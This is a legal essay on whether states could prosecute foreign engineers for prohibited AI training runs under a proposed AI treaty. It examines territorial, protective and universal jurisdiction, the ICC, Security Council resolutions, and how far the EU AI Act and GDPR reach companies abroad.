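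Guillaume was then President of the International Court of Justice, which was hearing a dispute over an arrest warrant. A Belgian judge had issued it against Abdulaye Yerodia, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for atrocities that had no connection with Belgium. The Court ruled against Belgium because a serving foreign minister is immune, and did not decide whether Belgium had jurisdiction to begin with. (A minister in charge of a state AI project might claim similar protection while in office.)

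Several judges addressed the question anyway, and they disagreed. In their *Joint Separate Opinion*, Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal (2002) surveyed national laws and court decisions and found that almost none asserted pure universal jurisdiction, apart from Belgium's statute. Australia, Britain and Canada all required some connection to the country, and the Dutch Supreme Court required either Dutch nationality or presence in the Netherlands at the time of arrest. The three judges nevertheless concluded that international law did not rule out such jurisdiction, even over an absent suspect, if states observed certain safeguards. Van den Wyngaert, in her *Dissenting opinion*, went further and argued that international law positively permits it for war crimes and crimes against humanity. Another judge took the opposite view in a declaration published with the judgment (International Court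 of Justice, 2002), stating that the seriousness of an offence is not itself a ground of jurisdiction.

Some of the disagreement may come from confusing jurisdiction to prescribe with jurisdiction to enforce. O'Keefe (2004) criticises the judges for doing this when they discussed absent suspects.

States have since become more willing to prosecute foreigners for crimes committed abroad, at least when the suspect is on their territory. In 2022 a German court sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer who had moved to Germany, to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity in Damascus. But that case concerned torture and killing, whereas people might defend prohibited AI work as legitimate research.

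### The grounds applied to the four cases

The table assumes that the member has a clear law against the conduct and that no treaty gives it additional powers.

| Ground | 1. Works inside a party | 2. Works from home with a party's chips or company | 3. Works at home, then travels to a party | 4. Works at home and stays there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Yes | Yes if the prohibited computing happens there; doubtful if only an account or a payment does | No | No |
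| Effects | Not needed | Only with actual or intended harm there | Only with actual or intended harm there | Only with actual or intended harm there |
| Offender's nationality | No, unless she is also the party's national | As in case 1, though the party may regulate its own company | As in case 1 | As in case 1 |
| Victim's nationality | Not needed | Only after harm to the party's nationals | Only after such harm | Only after such harm |
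| Protective principle | Not needed | A supporting argument | The best argument, but untested | The best argument, but untested |
| Universal jurisdiction | Not needed | Not a recognised universal crime | Not a recognised universal crime | The same, and many laws require presence |

Cases 3 and 4 have almost the same result because landing in a member country does not change which law applied to the engineer when she did the work. Turkey also arrested Demons after he sailed into its port, but its claim to apply its law to him rested on the earlier deaths of eight people on a Turkish ship.

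### Does superintelligence anywhere threaten every state?

The strongest argument for applying a state's law to the engineer in cases 3 and 4 is in Article XII of the MIRI draft, where the parties recognise that the development of superintelligence "anywhere on earth" would threaten all of them. Scher and colleagues use this to justify self-defence, but it could also support jurisdiction under the protective principle. If a state may imprison a foreigner for counterfeiting its banknotes abroad, it seems odd that it may not imprison one for developing something that could destroy the state.

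The protective principle has always covered acts that endanger a state as well as acts that have already injured it, so the fact that the harm has not happened yet is not a decisive objection. A forger commits a crime before anyone spends the notes, and a plot to kill an ambassador is a crime even if it fails.

It matters more that the danger is disputed. No government doubts that forged money harms a currency, and nearly all of them punish forgery themselves. But the engineer's government may sincerely believe her project is safe or will cure diseases. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts differ, with many putting the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. They also cite a 2023 survey, taken at top AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.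 Such figures are more than enough to justify a precaution at home, but it is harder to say that they entitle one state to overrule another's judgement about what happens in the other's territory. There is usually no neutral body to settle the matter first, so the state that feels threatened would be judging its own case.

The argument would also in effect turn the protective principle into universal jurisdiction, because if every state is threatened, every state has jurisdiction. Governments could make the same argument about other supposed threats. A low-lying island could prosecute foreign oil executives for endangering its existence, and an authoritarian government could say the same of foreign journalists. A risk of extinction may be different in kind, but the rule would have to state that distinction, and other states would have to accept it.

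Terrorism is the closest precedent for expanding the principle. Oxman suggests that states accepted wider jurisdiction over terrorists partly because terrorism so often aims to coerce governments. AI developers usually aren't trying to coerce anyone, so that reason mostly doesn't apply to them. States also extended much of their jurisdiction over terrorists by treaty and with the backing of the Security Council.

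A narrow law would therefore have a much better chance than a broad one. The protective principle could plausibly cover a foreigner who knowingly helps to build an AI system for attacking a member's networks or disabling its government. It might also cover a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence if the evidence of danger became much stronger. The principle is a poor fit for the draft's compute limit, because that limit applies whatever the developer's aim. Courts in a member country might still defer to their own government's view of the threat, but the foreigner's government would be unlikely to accept their ruling.

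### Could reckless AI development become a universal crime?

The MIRI draft's footnote on crimes against humanity describes a researcher who acts "at the expense of the people of Earth". Existing law does not cover this conduct. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a crime against humanity is an act such as murder or torture, committed knowingly as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. Training a model is not an attack, and the Statute also generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Someone who accepts a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is extremely reckless, but does not know that the catastrophe will follow.

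States would therefore need a new offence, and calling it grave would not be enough to make it a universal crime under customary law. Many states would have to pass laws that expressly cover foreigners with no connection to them. Some would then have to bring prosecutions, and others, above all the home states of the accused, would have to accept those prosecutions as lawful. States' reasons would matter as well as their conduct. In *Lotus*, the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to infer a rule from the rarity of prosecutions, because states may hold back without feeling any duty to do so. But it gave weight to governments' failure to protest when other countries tried their sailors. Protests from states with large AI industries would count heavily against the new crime, and a state that objected consistently while the rule was forming could normally claim exemption from it.

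Such jurisdiction has gained acceptance slowly, even for older crimes. Genocide has had its own convention since 1948, but more than half a century later Higgins and colleagues found only cautious and divided court decisions. They also describe the jurisdiction in the British proceedings against Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, as clearly based on a treaty. By then, almost every government publicly condemned torture. There is no comparable consensus against reckless AI development, and some of the most powerful governments are competing to be first.

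The comparison with piracy does not help much either, because pirates attack ships in places that no government controls. A large data centre normally stands in a country that has police, courts and a power company but whose government doesn't want to use them. A new universal crime would take that decision away from the government, which is a much larger step than allowing states to act where no government has control. Custom could still come to recognise such a crime, most likely after a serious accident that changed many governments' minds at once. A widely ratified treaty that defines the offence would be quicker than waiting for custom, though it raises its own problem about the nationals of states that don't join.

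### Limits on using these powers

A state with a ground of jurisdiction may still have reasons not to use it. Passing a law can itself provoke a protest, since it implies a threat of enforcement. Jurisdiction should also be reasonable. Serdy warns against letting a state with a weak connection displace one with a stronger connection merely because it acted first. For AI, this suggests that a member should approach the home state before charging anyone, and should prosecute the people who run a project rather than every engineer in it. The member should also make some allowance for people whose own government orders them to do the work, because they cannot obey both countries.

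Fair notice is the engineer's best defence in case 3. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids convicting people of acts that were not crimes under national or international law when they committed them. A member could answer that its own law already prohibited the training run, but a law she had never heard of, in a country she had no dealings with, gave her little warning. In 2011 an American appeals court ruled on the case of Monzer al-Kassar, a Syrian arms dealer who had agreed to supply weapons for killing Americans. It held that fair notice did not require him to foresee a trial in the United States, so long as he understood that his conduct was criminal and could lead to prosecution somewhere. Unlike an arms dealer, who can be expected to know that, an engineer with a lawful job at home may have no reason to think that her work is criminal or could lead to prosecution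 anywhere.

Members could easily reduce the unfairness by publishing the offence in the languages of the main AI countries, writing to the laboratories concerned and applying the law only to work done after a grace period. Someone who carried on after a personal warning would find it much harder to claim she hadn't known about the law, though she could still argue that the member had no right to make it.

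American courts also presume that Congress legislates only for American territory unless a statute clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court used this presumption to reject a claim by Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia, even though some of the alleged deception had taken place in Florida. If a statute has no clear foreign reach, the courts ask whether the conduct it focuses on happened in the United States. An American ban on large training runs could therefore apply to a foreigner who used chips in Virginia, even if the ban didn't mention foreigners. For the ban to cover a run on chips in her own country, Congress would have to say so plainly. Congress has the power to do that, even where other states would regard the law as a breach of international law.

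## Can a treaty reach nationals of states that never joined?

If Congress alone made it a crime for foreigners to train large models in their own countries, other governments could dismiss the law as American overreach. Under a treaty, many governments would recognize the same offence, but some suspects would still be nationals of states that had not joined. Two kinds of treaty already cover such suspects. Most terrorism conventions require each party to prosecute any suspect it finds on its territory or extradite them to a state that will. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which can try some nationals of states that have not joined it.

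### The duty to prosecute or extradite

The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking became a model for later treaties. It requires each party to make hijacking a serious crime and to give its courts power over any hijacker found on its territory, even if the hijacking happened elsewhere and involved none of its citizens. A party that finds a suspect and does not extradite him must, "without exception whatsoever", "submit the case to its competent authorities for the purpose of prosecution". Prosecutors may still decide that the evidence is too weak for a trial. The 1971 Montreal Convention on aircraft sabotage states this duty in the same words, which an American appeals court quoted in *United States v. Yousef* (2003).

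Later conventions on hostage-taking, torture, terrorism at sea and attacks on diplomats contain similar duties. Scharf points out that none of them is limited to nationals of its parties. The same is true of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions on international wars, which the United States signed but never ratified. Scharf quotes the Canadian lawyer William Schabas, who says that because Canada ratified the protocol, it must prosecute American soldiers for grave breaches committed anywhere in the world.

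An AI treaty could copy this clause almost word for word, and the MIRI draft has nothing like it. The clause would be most useful against an engineer who carries out a prohibited run in one party to the treaty and then flies to another. The second country may otherwise have no law under which to try her and no duty to send her back, and the clause would require it to do one or the other. If she flies home to a non-party instead, the clause would not help, because her government never accepted it.

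Drafters would also have to decide whether to include purely domestic cases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jurisdictional Requirements*, the hostage convention does not apply when the crime took place in a single country, the hostage and the suspect are both nationals of that country, and the suspect is still there. An AI treaty with a similar exclusion would not cover the engineer if she stayed at home (case 4), but would cover her if she later travelled to a state party (case 3). Whether that state could lawfully try her is a harder question, and the court decisions on it are less helpful than they first appear.

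### Yunis and Yousef

Supporters of broad treaty jurisdiction most often cite the case of Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese hijacker. In June 1985, he and four other armed men seized a Royal Jordanian airliner in Beirut and demanded that all Palestinians leave Lebanon. They later released the passengers and blew up the plane in Beirut. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's case summary, *United States of America v. Fawaz Yunis*, describes how the FBI lured him onto a yacht two years later and arrested him in international waters. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, hostage-taking and air piracy. He received concurrent sentences, the longest of which was thirty years for hostage-taking, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 1991.

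Lebanon was a party to only one of the two conventions behind these charges. It had joined the hijacking convention in August 1973, according to the *Status of Lebanon with Regard to International Air Law Instruments*, kept by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. It had not joined the hostage convention, so the hostage-taking charge is the relevant one here. Yunis was also arrested on that charge. American prosecutors could bring the hijacking charge only once he was in the United States, because the plane was not American and had never landed there.

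Scharf, then a lawyer for the State Department's counter-terrorism bureau, recalls that officials saw the result as an important precedent for prosecuting nationals of non-parties. But two of the passengers were American, and the US hostage-taking statute applies whenever the offender or a hostage is American. The court also held that international law allowed the prosecution, partly because some victims were American and partly because the court considered hostage-taking a universal crime. It therefore never had to decide whether the convention alone would have been enough.

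Ramzi Yousef's case had a weaker link to the United States. He planned to blow up a dozen American airliners, and in December 1994 he tested his method on a Philippine Airlines flight to Japan, killing a Japanese passenger. There was no evidence that any Americans were on board. Pakistan later extradited Yousef to the United States over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and prosecutors added the aircraft charges.

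The trial judge had allowed the charge over the Philippine flight partly because the judge considered bombing a plane a universal crime. The appeals court, in the judgment published by Justia, said this was wrong. It held that a universal crime must be one that all nations condemn and that by its nature happens outside any state or where no state can punish it. It also said that courts could not add new crimes by analogy, and that governments did not agree on what terrorism was. The court still upheld the conviction under the American statute, the Montreal Convention and the protective principle, which applied because the bombing was a rehearsal for attacks on the United States.

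The court also described the convention's prosecute-or-extradite rule as "a jurisdictional agreement among contracting States", not a form of universal jurisdiction. The State Department had told the Senate the opposite in 1988, saying that a treaty achieves universal jurisdiction whenever it lets a state prosecute any offender present on its territory. If the court is right, the parties have permitted each other to try their nationals but non-parties have not, so a party would need some other ground to try a non-party's national.

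Yousef's own case did not test whether a treaty can reach nationals of states that never joined. He is usually described as a Pakistani born in Kuwait, and the ICAO's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* shows that both countries had joined the Montreal Convention by the end of 1979. Scharf offers two further American precedents. One concerns Rezaq, a Palestinian who hijacked an Egyptian airliner when Palestine had not joined the hijacking convention. The other concerns Honduran and Colombian drug smugglers whom the United States caught on ships without a valid nationality. Neither settles much, because few governments then treated Palestine as a state that could join such treaties, and a stateless ship has no flag state to object.

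Scholars have disagreed about whether the hostage convention gives jurisdiction over nationals of states that never joined it. Jordan Paust called such jurisdiction "highly suspect" in 1987. Malvina Halberstam replied that terrorists often come from states that encourage terrorism, so a convention that exempted non-parties' nationals would fail against the people it was most needed for. She thought the case for jurisdiction was even stronger if the crime took place inside a party, because that state could try the offender itself and could agree to let others do so.

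Halberstam's second argument is better. It covers an engineer of any nationality who breaks the law in one member state and flees to another. Halberstam's first argument shows why an AI coalition would want to reach outsiders, since a state that hosts a dangerous project is the least likely to join, but it does not show that the coalition has the right to reach them.

Governments have mostly been able to ignore the problem because few states are outside these conventions. The Montreal Convention has 190 parties, and the United Nations' International Convention against the Taking of Hostages has 176. States that stay out generally punish hijacking and kidnapping too, so they have little reason to defend a citizen tried abroad for either crime. With an AI treaty, at least one large state would probably stay out and regard the prohibited work as an achievement.

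### Handing the suspect to an international court

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Aggression has separate, narrower rules. For the other crimes, Article 12(2) of the Rome Statute lets the court act if the crime took place on a party's territory or the accused is a national of a party. The court can therefore try a national of a non-party for a crime committed on a party's territory. Under Article 12(3), a non-party can also accept the court's jurisdiction for particular crimes.

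This rule was a compromise reached on the last day of the conference. Germany wanted the court to have automatic jurisdiction over the main crimes. South Korea proposed requiring only one of four states to be a party, with the state holding the suspect among the four. The United States wanted to require the consent of the accused's own state in every case except genocide. When that failed, it proposed exempting official acts that a non-party acknowledged as its own, but the conference rejected this too. The United States was one of seven states that voted against the treaty.

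The International Criminal Court has since applied the rule to leaders of powerful countries. Russia is not a party, but Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and in 2023 the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin. It issued one for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in 2024 on the basis that Palestine is a party. Both governments rejected the court's authority, and the United States has imposed sanctions on court officials.

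In 2018, the court's judges also held that only part of a crime has to take place on a party's territory. Myanmar is not a party, but its forces had driven Rohingya people into Bangladesh, which is a party. The judges reasoned that crossing the border was an element of deportation. If states ever set up a court for AI offences, the same reasoning would support its jurisdiction in case 2, where the training run takes place in a party's data centre.

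### Is the outsider state being bound?

Opponents of Article 12 argue that it breaks the third-state rule. David Scheffer, the American ambassador who led the negotiations in Rome, made this argument to the Senate in 1998. Jay Sekulow and Robert Ash defended a similar position in a 2020 reply to the legal scholar Dapo Akande, arguing that the court has no lawful power over nationals of a state that has neither joined nor consented.

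Scharf answers that the objection confuses a state's duties with its citizens' exposure to prosecution. The Rome Statute requires parties to fund the court, hand over suspects and supply evidence, but it requires none of this from non-parties, even when their citizens are on trial. Philippe Kirsch, who chaired the Rome conference, said that people who travel are subject to the criminal law of the places they visit, including laws those places adopted because of a treaty.

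Morris (2001), in *High Crimes and Misconceptions*, accepts that an international court can reasonably judge individuals, but argues that some trials are really disputes between governments. If a soldier is on trial for using a weapon that his government considers lawful, the judges have to decide whether the government was right. States rarely let outsiders decide such questions without their consent. They usually prefer negotiation, which leaves room for compromise and does not create a precedent. The treaties behind the International Court of Justice and the World Trade Organization's dispute system let states keep much of that choice, whereas Article 12 takes it away from non-parties.

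Scharf replies that convicting an official does not formally decide whether the official's state broke the law, and that separate courts deal with the two questions. He also rejects Morris's comparison with private law, where a creditor may not transfer a debt in a way that harms the debtor. He argues that in a criminal case the accused, not the accused's government, is in the debtor's position.

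Scharf seems to have the stronger legal argument, but Morris describes what an AI trial would probably be like. Suppose the engineer works in a government laboratory. To convict her, the court would have to find that the government's project was prohibited, and perhaps that its safety claims were false. It would have to decide this on contested technical evidence, while the government insisted that the work was lawful and valuable. Morris thinks binding judgments are poorly suited to disputes in which the facts are unclear or the law is unsettled, and here both would be true. A trial of someone at a private company that had deceived its own government would be much easier to justify.

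### What the parties can give a court

Supporters of the ICC's jurisdiction disagree about its source. On one view, parties delegate their own powers to the court. A state could try a foreigner for murder committed on its soil, so it may let the court do so instead. Akande argued in 2003 that states had long delegated criminal jurisdiction to one another and to international courts without asking the accused's state. Monique Cormier, in a 2020 book on nationals of non-parties, also treats delegated territorial jurisdiction as central and examines how far it extends.

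States cannot delegate powers they do not have. Israel has used this point against the International Criminal Court. Under the Oslo Accords, Palestinian courts have no jurisdiction over Israelis, so Israel argues that Palestine has none to delegate.

Sadat (2023), in *The Conferred Jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court*, argues that the parties to the Rome Statute together *confer* jurisdiction on the ICC rather than delegating their own, and that the court's powers come from its treaty and from international law. States set up international courts, she argues, to do things their own courts cannot. No national court can normally judge a dispute between two sovereign states, yet states gave the International Court of Justice that power. The Nuremberg tribunal took a position closer to delegation when it said that the Allies had done together what any one of them might have done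 alone.

Delegation would give a court for AI offences a modest but solid basis for jurisdiction. Each party could delegate its power over training runs on its own territory, which would cover cases 1 and 2. Sadat's theory would not extend the court's reach to the other two cases. It does not limit a court to the powers of its members, but Sadat herself restricts it to crimes under international law, and unlicensed training is not one.

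### Where the argument is weakest

All these arguments work only if part of the crime happened in a consenting state or the act was already an international crime. Neither is true in cases 3 and 4, because the engineer did lawful work entirely inside a non-party state.

Morris notes that even the ICC has no jurisdiction over crimes that a non-party's nationals commit on that state's own territory, unless the state consents or the Security Council refers the matter. Had the court existed in the 1970s and Cambodia not joined it, the court could not have tried Pol Pot without that consent or a referral. A coalition that claimed more power than this over an AI engineer, for far less serious conduct, should expect other governments to object.

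The ICC's supporters also argue that its treaty did not create new crimes. Scharf reports that the drafters in Rome meant to include only acts that international law already prohibited, so that the court would not punish anyone retroactively. Similarly, Daniel Bodansky, whom Scharf cites, thinks parties to the torture convention may apply it to nationals of non-parties because customary law separately allows any state to prosecute torture. An AI treaty would have no such customary rule to support it.

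An AI coalition would find the argument from self-preservation most tempting. Verfassungsblog's *Why the International Criminal Court's Jurisdiction Doctrinally Attaches to Israeli and Russian Nationals* (2024) defends the ICC's jurisdiction by arguing that states' right to preserve themselves and the international order is more basic than treaty law. It draws on Grotius and Vattel, two founders of international law. Grotius thought rulers could punish grave violations of the law of nature anywhere, but Vattel objected that this "opens the door to all the passions of zealots and fanatics" and would have let a state punish only those who had injured it. The essay also applies the argument to aggression and atrocities, which every state already has a duty to avoid, but a training run is not yet a wrong of that kind.

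A treaty would still help a little in case 3. If sixty governments had agreed that a certain kind of run endangered them all, a party that invoked the protective principle would look less like it was acting on a fear only it held. Drafters could help more by making a connection to the parties part of the offence. For example, they could make it a crime to carry out a large run knowingly using chips smuggled out of a party. The engineer would then have joined a scheme that began on a party's territory, and the prosecute-or-extradite clause would apply to her in any party she entered. This would miss a project that relied entirely on domestic chips, but few countries can make advanced ones.

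### An ICC for AI?

In February 2025, Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, proposed in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that people designing a treaty to halt dangerous AI development should study the International Criminal Court (ICC). Pearce argues that comparisons with nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors are incomplete because private companies and individual researchers do most AI work. The ICC is the leading example of states jointly enforcing international duties against people instead of governments.

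Pearce is particularly interested in two features of the ICC. The first is complementarity, the rule that the court acts only when no state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting the case. An AI treaty could adopt this rule instead of inventing its own system of jurisdiction. The second is Part 9 of the Rome Statute, which sets out how parties must help the court. Pearce expects the data centre, the developers and the company in an AI case to be in different countries, so a court that could not demand help from others would have little power. He also wants international oversight to close what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", where a company does forbidden work in one country and profits from it in another.

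Pearce acknowledges that the ICC tries only individuals, whereas an AI treaty would mostly need to deal with companies, and that many people would consider exceeding a limit on AI development much less wicked than genocide. He also thinks governments are unlikely to agree to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court.

Complementarity would also work less well for states outside an AI treaty. A non-party can keep its soldiers out of the ICC by genuinely investigating them itself, since nearly every country already punishes murder and torture. But a government that allows large training runs has no offence to investigate. It could protect its engineers from an AI court only by passing the law it rejected when it stayed out of the treaty. The rule would work well among members, because all of them would have made such training runs an offence.

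Part 9 also binds only the parties, and the court can only invite other states to help. An AI court with the same limits would therefore get less cooperation from states outside the treaty, where it would need it most. Criminal trials are also slow, taking years and starting only after the training run is over. Regulators could close much of the loophole without a trial by barring the offending company from selling its model in their markets.

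Pearce's proposal is therefore most useful for the individual provisions that the MIRI draft could adopt. A shared definition of the offence, firm duties to exchange evidence and a rule about which country prosecutes first would all improve the draft. None of them requires a new court, and ordinary national courts could start using them sooner.

### Binding the outsider through custom

The parties could also try to bind the outside state itself. If that state had to prohibit the work, the engineer would be breaking the law at home, and most of the difficulty in cases 3 and 4 would disappear.

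One way a treaty can reach nationals of states that never joined is for its main rule to become customary law. The 1977 Geneva protocol shows that this can happen even when a great power refuses to ratify. By 2000 it had 155 parties, and the United States had declared that many of its provisions already reflected custom. The American air force and navy used its wording in their handbooks for commanders. But the United States agreed with much of the protocol and objected mainly to provisions that might help armed liberation movements, whereas a state outside an AI treaty might reject its central rule.

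In the 1960s, West Germany had signed but not ratified a convention on the continental shelf. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the convention's rule for drawing boundaries bound it anyway, as customary law. The International Court of Justice disagreed in 1969. It said that a treaty rule could become custom fairly quickly, but only if participation was widespread and representative and included the states whose interests were specially affected. By that standard, ratification by a hundred countries without an AI industry would not make up for the absence of one leading AI country.

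### Binding the outsider through the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council can act much faster. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it may order measures once it finds a threat to international peace, and every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. Morris accepts that this is arguably consent, because a state takes on the duty when it joins the UN. A resolution can therefore, without breaking the third-state rule, bind a state that refused an AI treaty.

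The best precedent is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed unanimously in April 2004, soon after a network that sold Pakistani nuclear technology was exposed. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups and individuals from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and control their export. The resolution binds even India, Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to license large training runs, keep a register of large computing clusters and make unlicensed runs a crime.

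Such a resolution would give the engineer's home state a duty to act in case 4, which no treaty could do without that state's consent. But Resolution 1540 applies only to people who act without the lawful authority of any state, so an AI resolution with the same wording would not cover the engineer's project if a government licensed or ran it. The Council could drop that limit, but governments would resist restrictions on their own conduct far more strongly than a rule against terrorists. Even in 2004, India told the Council that it would not accept outside norms on matters that belonged to its own parliament.

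The larger obstacle is the veto. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block a Chapter VII resolution, even one aimed at their own projects. In 2014, Russia and China vetoed a proposal to refer the war in Syria to the ICC, although the other thirteen members of the Security Council supported it. When no permanent member objects, the Council can give the court jurisdiction over people it could not otherwise try. It referred Darfur to the ICC in 2005, although Sudan was not a party, and in October 2025 the court convicted a Sudanese militia leader, Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman. The conviction came twenty years after the referral and was for crimes already in the court's statute.

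The veto's importance depends on who founds the AI treaty. If middle powers went first, the United States or China could block any resolution against its own companies. If those two founded it together, as MIRI proposes, the Council could probably act against most remaining outsiders, unless Russia, France or Britain wanted to protect one. Any resolution would still depend on each government to enforce it at home. A government that wanted the project to continue could pass the required law and report this to the UN without ever inspecting the data centre.

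## How are foreign AI companies reached where they do business?

A party can regulate what a foreign company does on the party's territory without approval from the Security Council or consent from any other government. How much the party can achieve depends on what the company has there.

Police can raid a foreign AI company's office if it has one in the country. A court can collect a fine from the company's local bank account, its subsidiary, or customers who owe it money. Prosecutors can charge a local manager, or a foreign executive who visits. Even if the company has nothing in the country, a regulator can order local internet providers to block its website. A company that wants to keep its customers there will often obey orders that the country cannot enforce.

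Brazil used most of these tools in 2024 against X, Elon Musk's social network, which had refused court orders to suspend certain accounts. In August, X closed its Brazilian office after a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, threatened to arrest its local representative. Moraes then ordered X blocked across the country and took 18.35 million reais in unpaid fines from the Brazilian bank accounts of X and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. By October, X had appointed a new representative, suspended the accounts and paid the remaining 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines, and Moraes lifted the block. Brazil could still enforce its orders after the office closed because X had money and millions of users in the country.

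### Who the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies this approach to AI in more detail than any other law. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. It also covers importers, distributors and organisations in the EU that use AI systems.

Another clause covers providers and users outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a bank in Lyon sends loan applications to a contractor in Singapore, whose AI system ranks them. The system never enters the EU, but the Act covers the contractor because the bank uses the ranking. The Act's preamble describes this kind of outsourcing and refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, so a provider that did not intend its output to be used there has a good argument that it is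 not covered.

The output clause mentions only AI systems, meaning applications that people use. The duties that matter for frontier AI are those for general-purpose models, and they apply only if someone places the model on the EU market. The Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes and, generally, research and development before release. The engineer in case 4, who does all her work at home, would therefore be outside the Act unless her employer planned to sell the model in Europe. Even if she worked in an EU country, as in case 1, the Act would not stop her from training a model that nobody intended to release.

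Foreign developers must also give regulators a point of contact. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The European Commission's *Article 22* sets out a similar duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The representative may be only a small office that holds documents and answers letters, with none of the provider's money or servers. It must also resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, so a defiant company could lose its representative when regulators most need one.

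The Act regulates open releases more lightly. Article 2(12), quoted by the consultancy DATUREX, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk systems, prohibited ones and those subject to the transparency rules. Other articles excuse providers of open models from most of the documentation and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training DeepSeek-R1 took fewer, roughly 4 × 10²⁴, although the MIRI draft would have prohibited it.

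### What the EU can enforce at the end of 2026

The AI Act's rules take effect in stages, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of them. The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Rules | Apply from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
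| Transparency about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | In force; older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse images | 2 December 2026 | Newly in force |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

The postponement also delays the duty of foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative, because Article 22, which sets that duty, is in the same part of the Act. The equivalent duty for providers of general-purpose models already applies.

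For the first year, developers of those models had duties that nobody could enforce. The European Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine them only on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it and order corrective measures, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7 percent.

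Fines based on worldwide turnover are a serious threat to a company that wants to stay in Europe, but they may encourage others to leave. A company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of €600 million. If it sold only €400 million a year in the EU, the fine would exceed a full year of its sales there.

The EU's AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. But it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in California or Hangzhou without local permission. If a developer refuses access, the AI Office can fine it and take its model off the EU market, but the model keeps running elsewhere. So far the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and it plans to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short, according to CADE's *European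 Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The new ban on sexual images shows the limits of regulating a market. It covers systems built to make such images and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards. But the regulation's preamble says the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities". That makes sense for image generators, which do harm when people use them, but a ban that allows development would be useless against a system that its opponents consider dangerous as soon as it exists.

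### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

The AI Act's enforcement record is only a few months old. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has a longer record and also applies to companies abroad that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

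None of these regulators appears to have collected anything. The Greek newsroom Solomon (2025), in a joint investigation with Italy's IrpiMedia, reported that Clearview had paid none of its roughly €100 million in European penalties. Six months later, the Austrian privacy group noyb said the fines were still unpaid and that the company had no establishment in the EU (The Star, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). The regulators could apply their law to Clearview but had no Clearview assets to seize.

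Clearview could not ignore a privacy lawsuit at home so easily, because American courts had power over the company, its shares and its owners. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave people whose faces were in Clearview's database a 23 percent stake in the company. The stake was then worth about $52 million.

The British case has mostly been about jurisdiction. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled both the fine and the order. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* recounts that the tribunal accepted that the law applied to companies located abroad, including Clearview, but decided that it did not cover the subject matter of the case. Clearview's customers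 were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal thought that British data law could not regulate what those agencies did.

On appeal, the Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains that a foreign state's immunity covers people who exercise its sovereign authority, but not a company's commercial activities. By the same reasoning, a contract to train models for its government would not by itself give an AI company the government's immunity. A laboratory that was itself part of the state would have a stronger claim to immunity.

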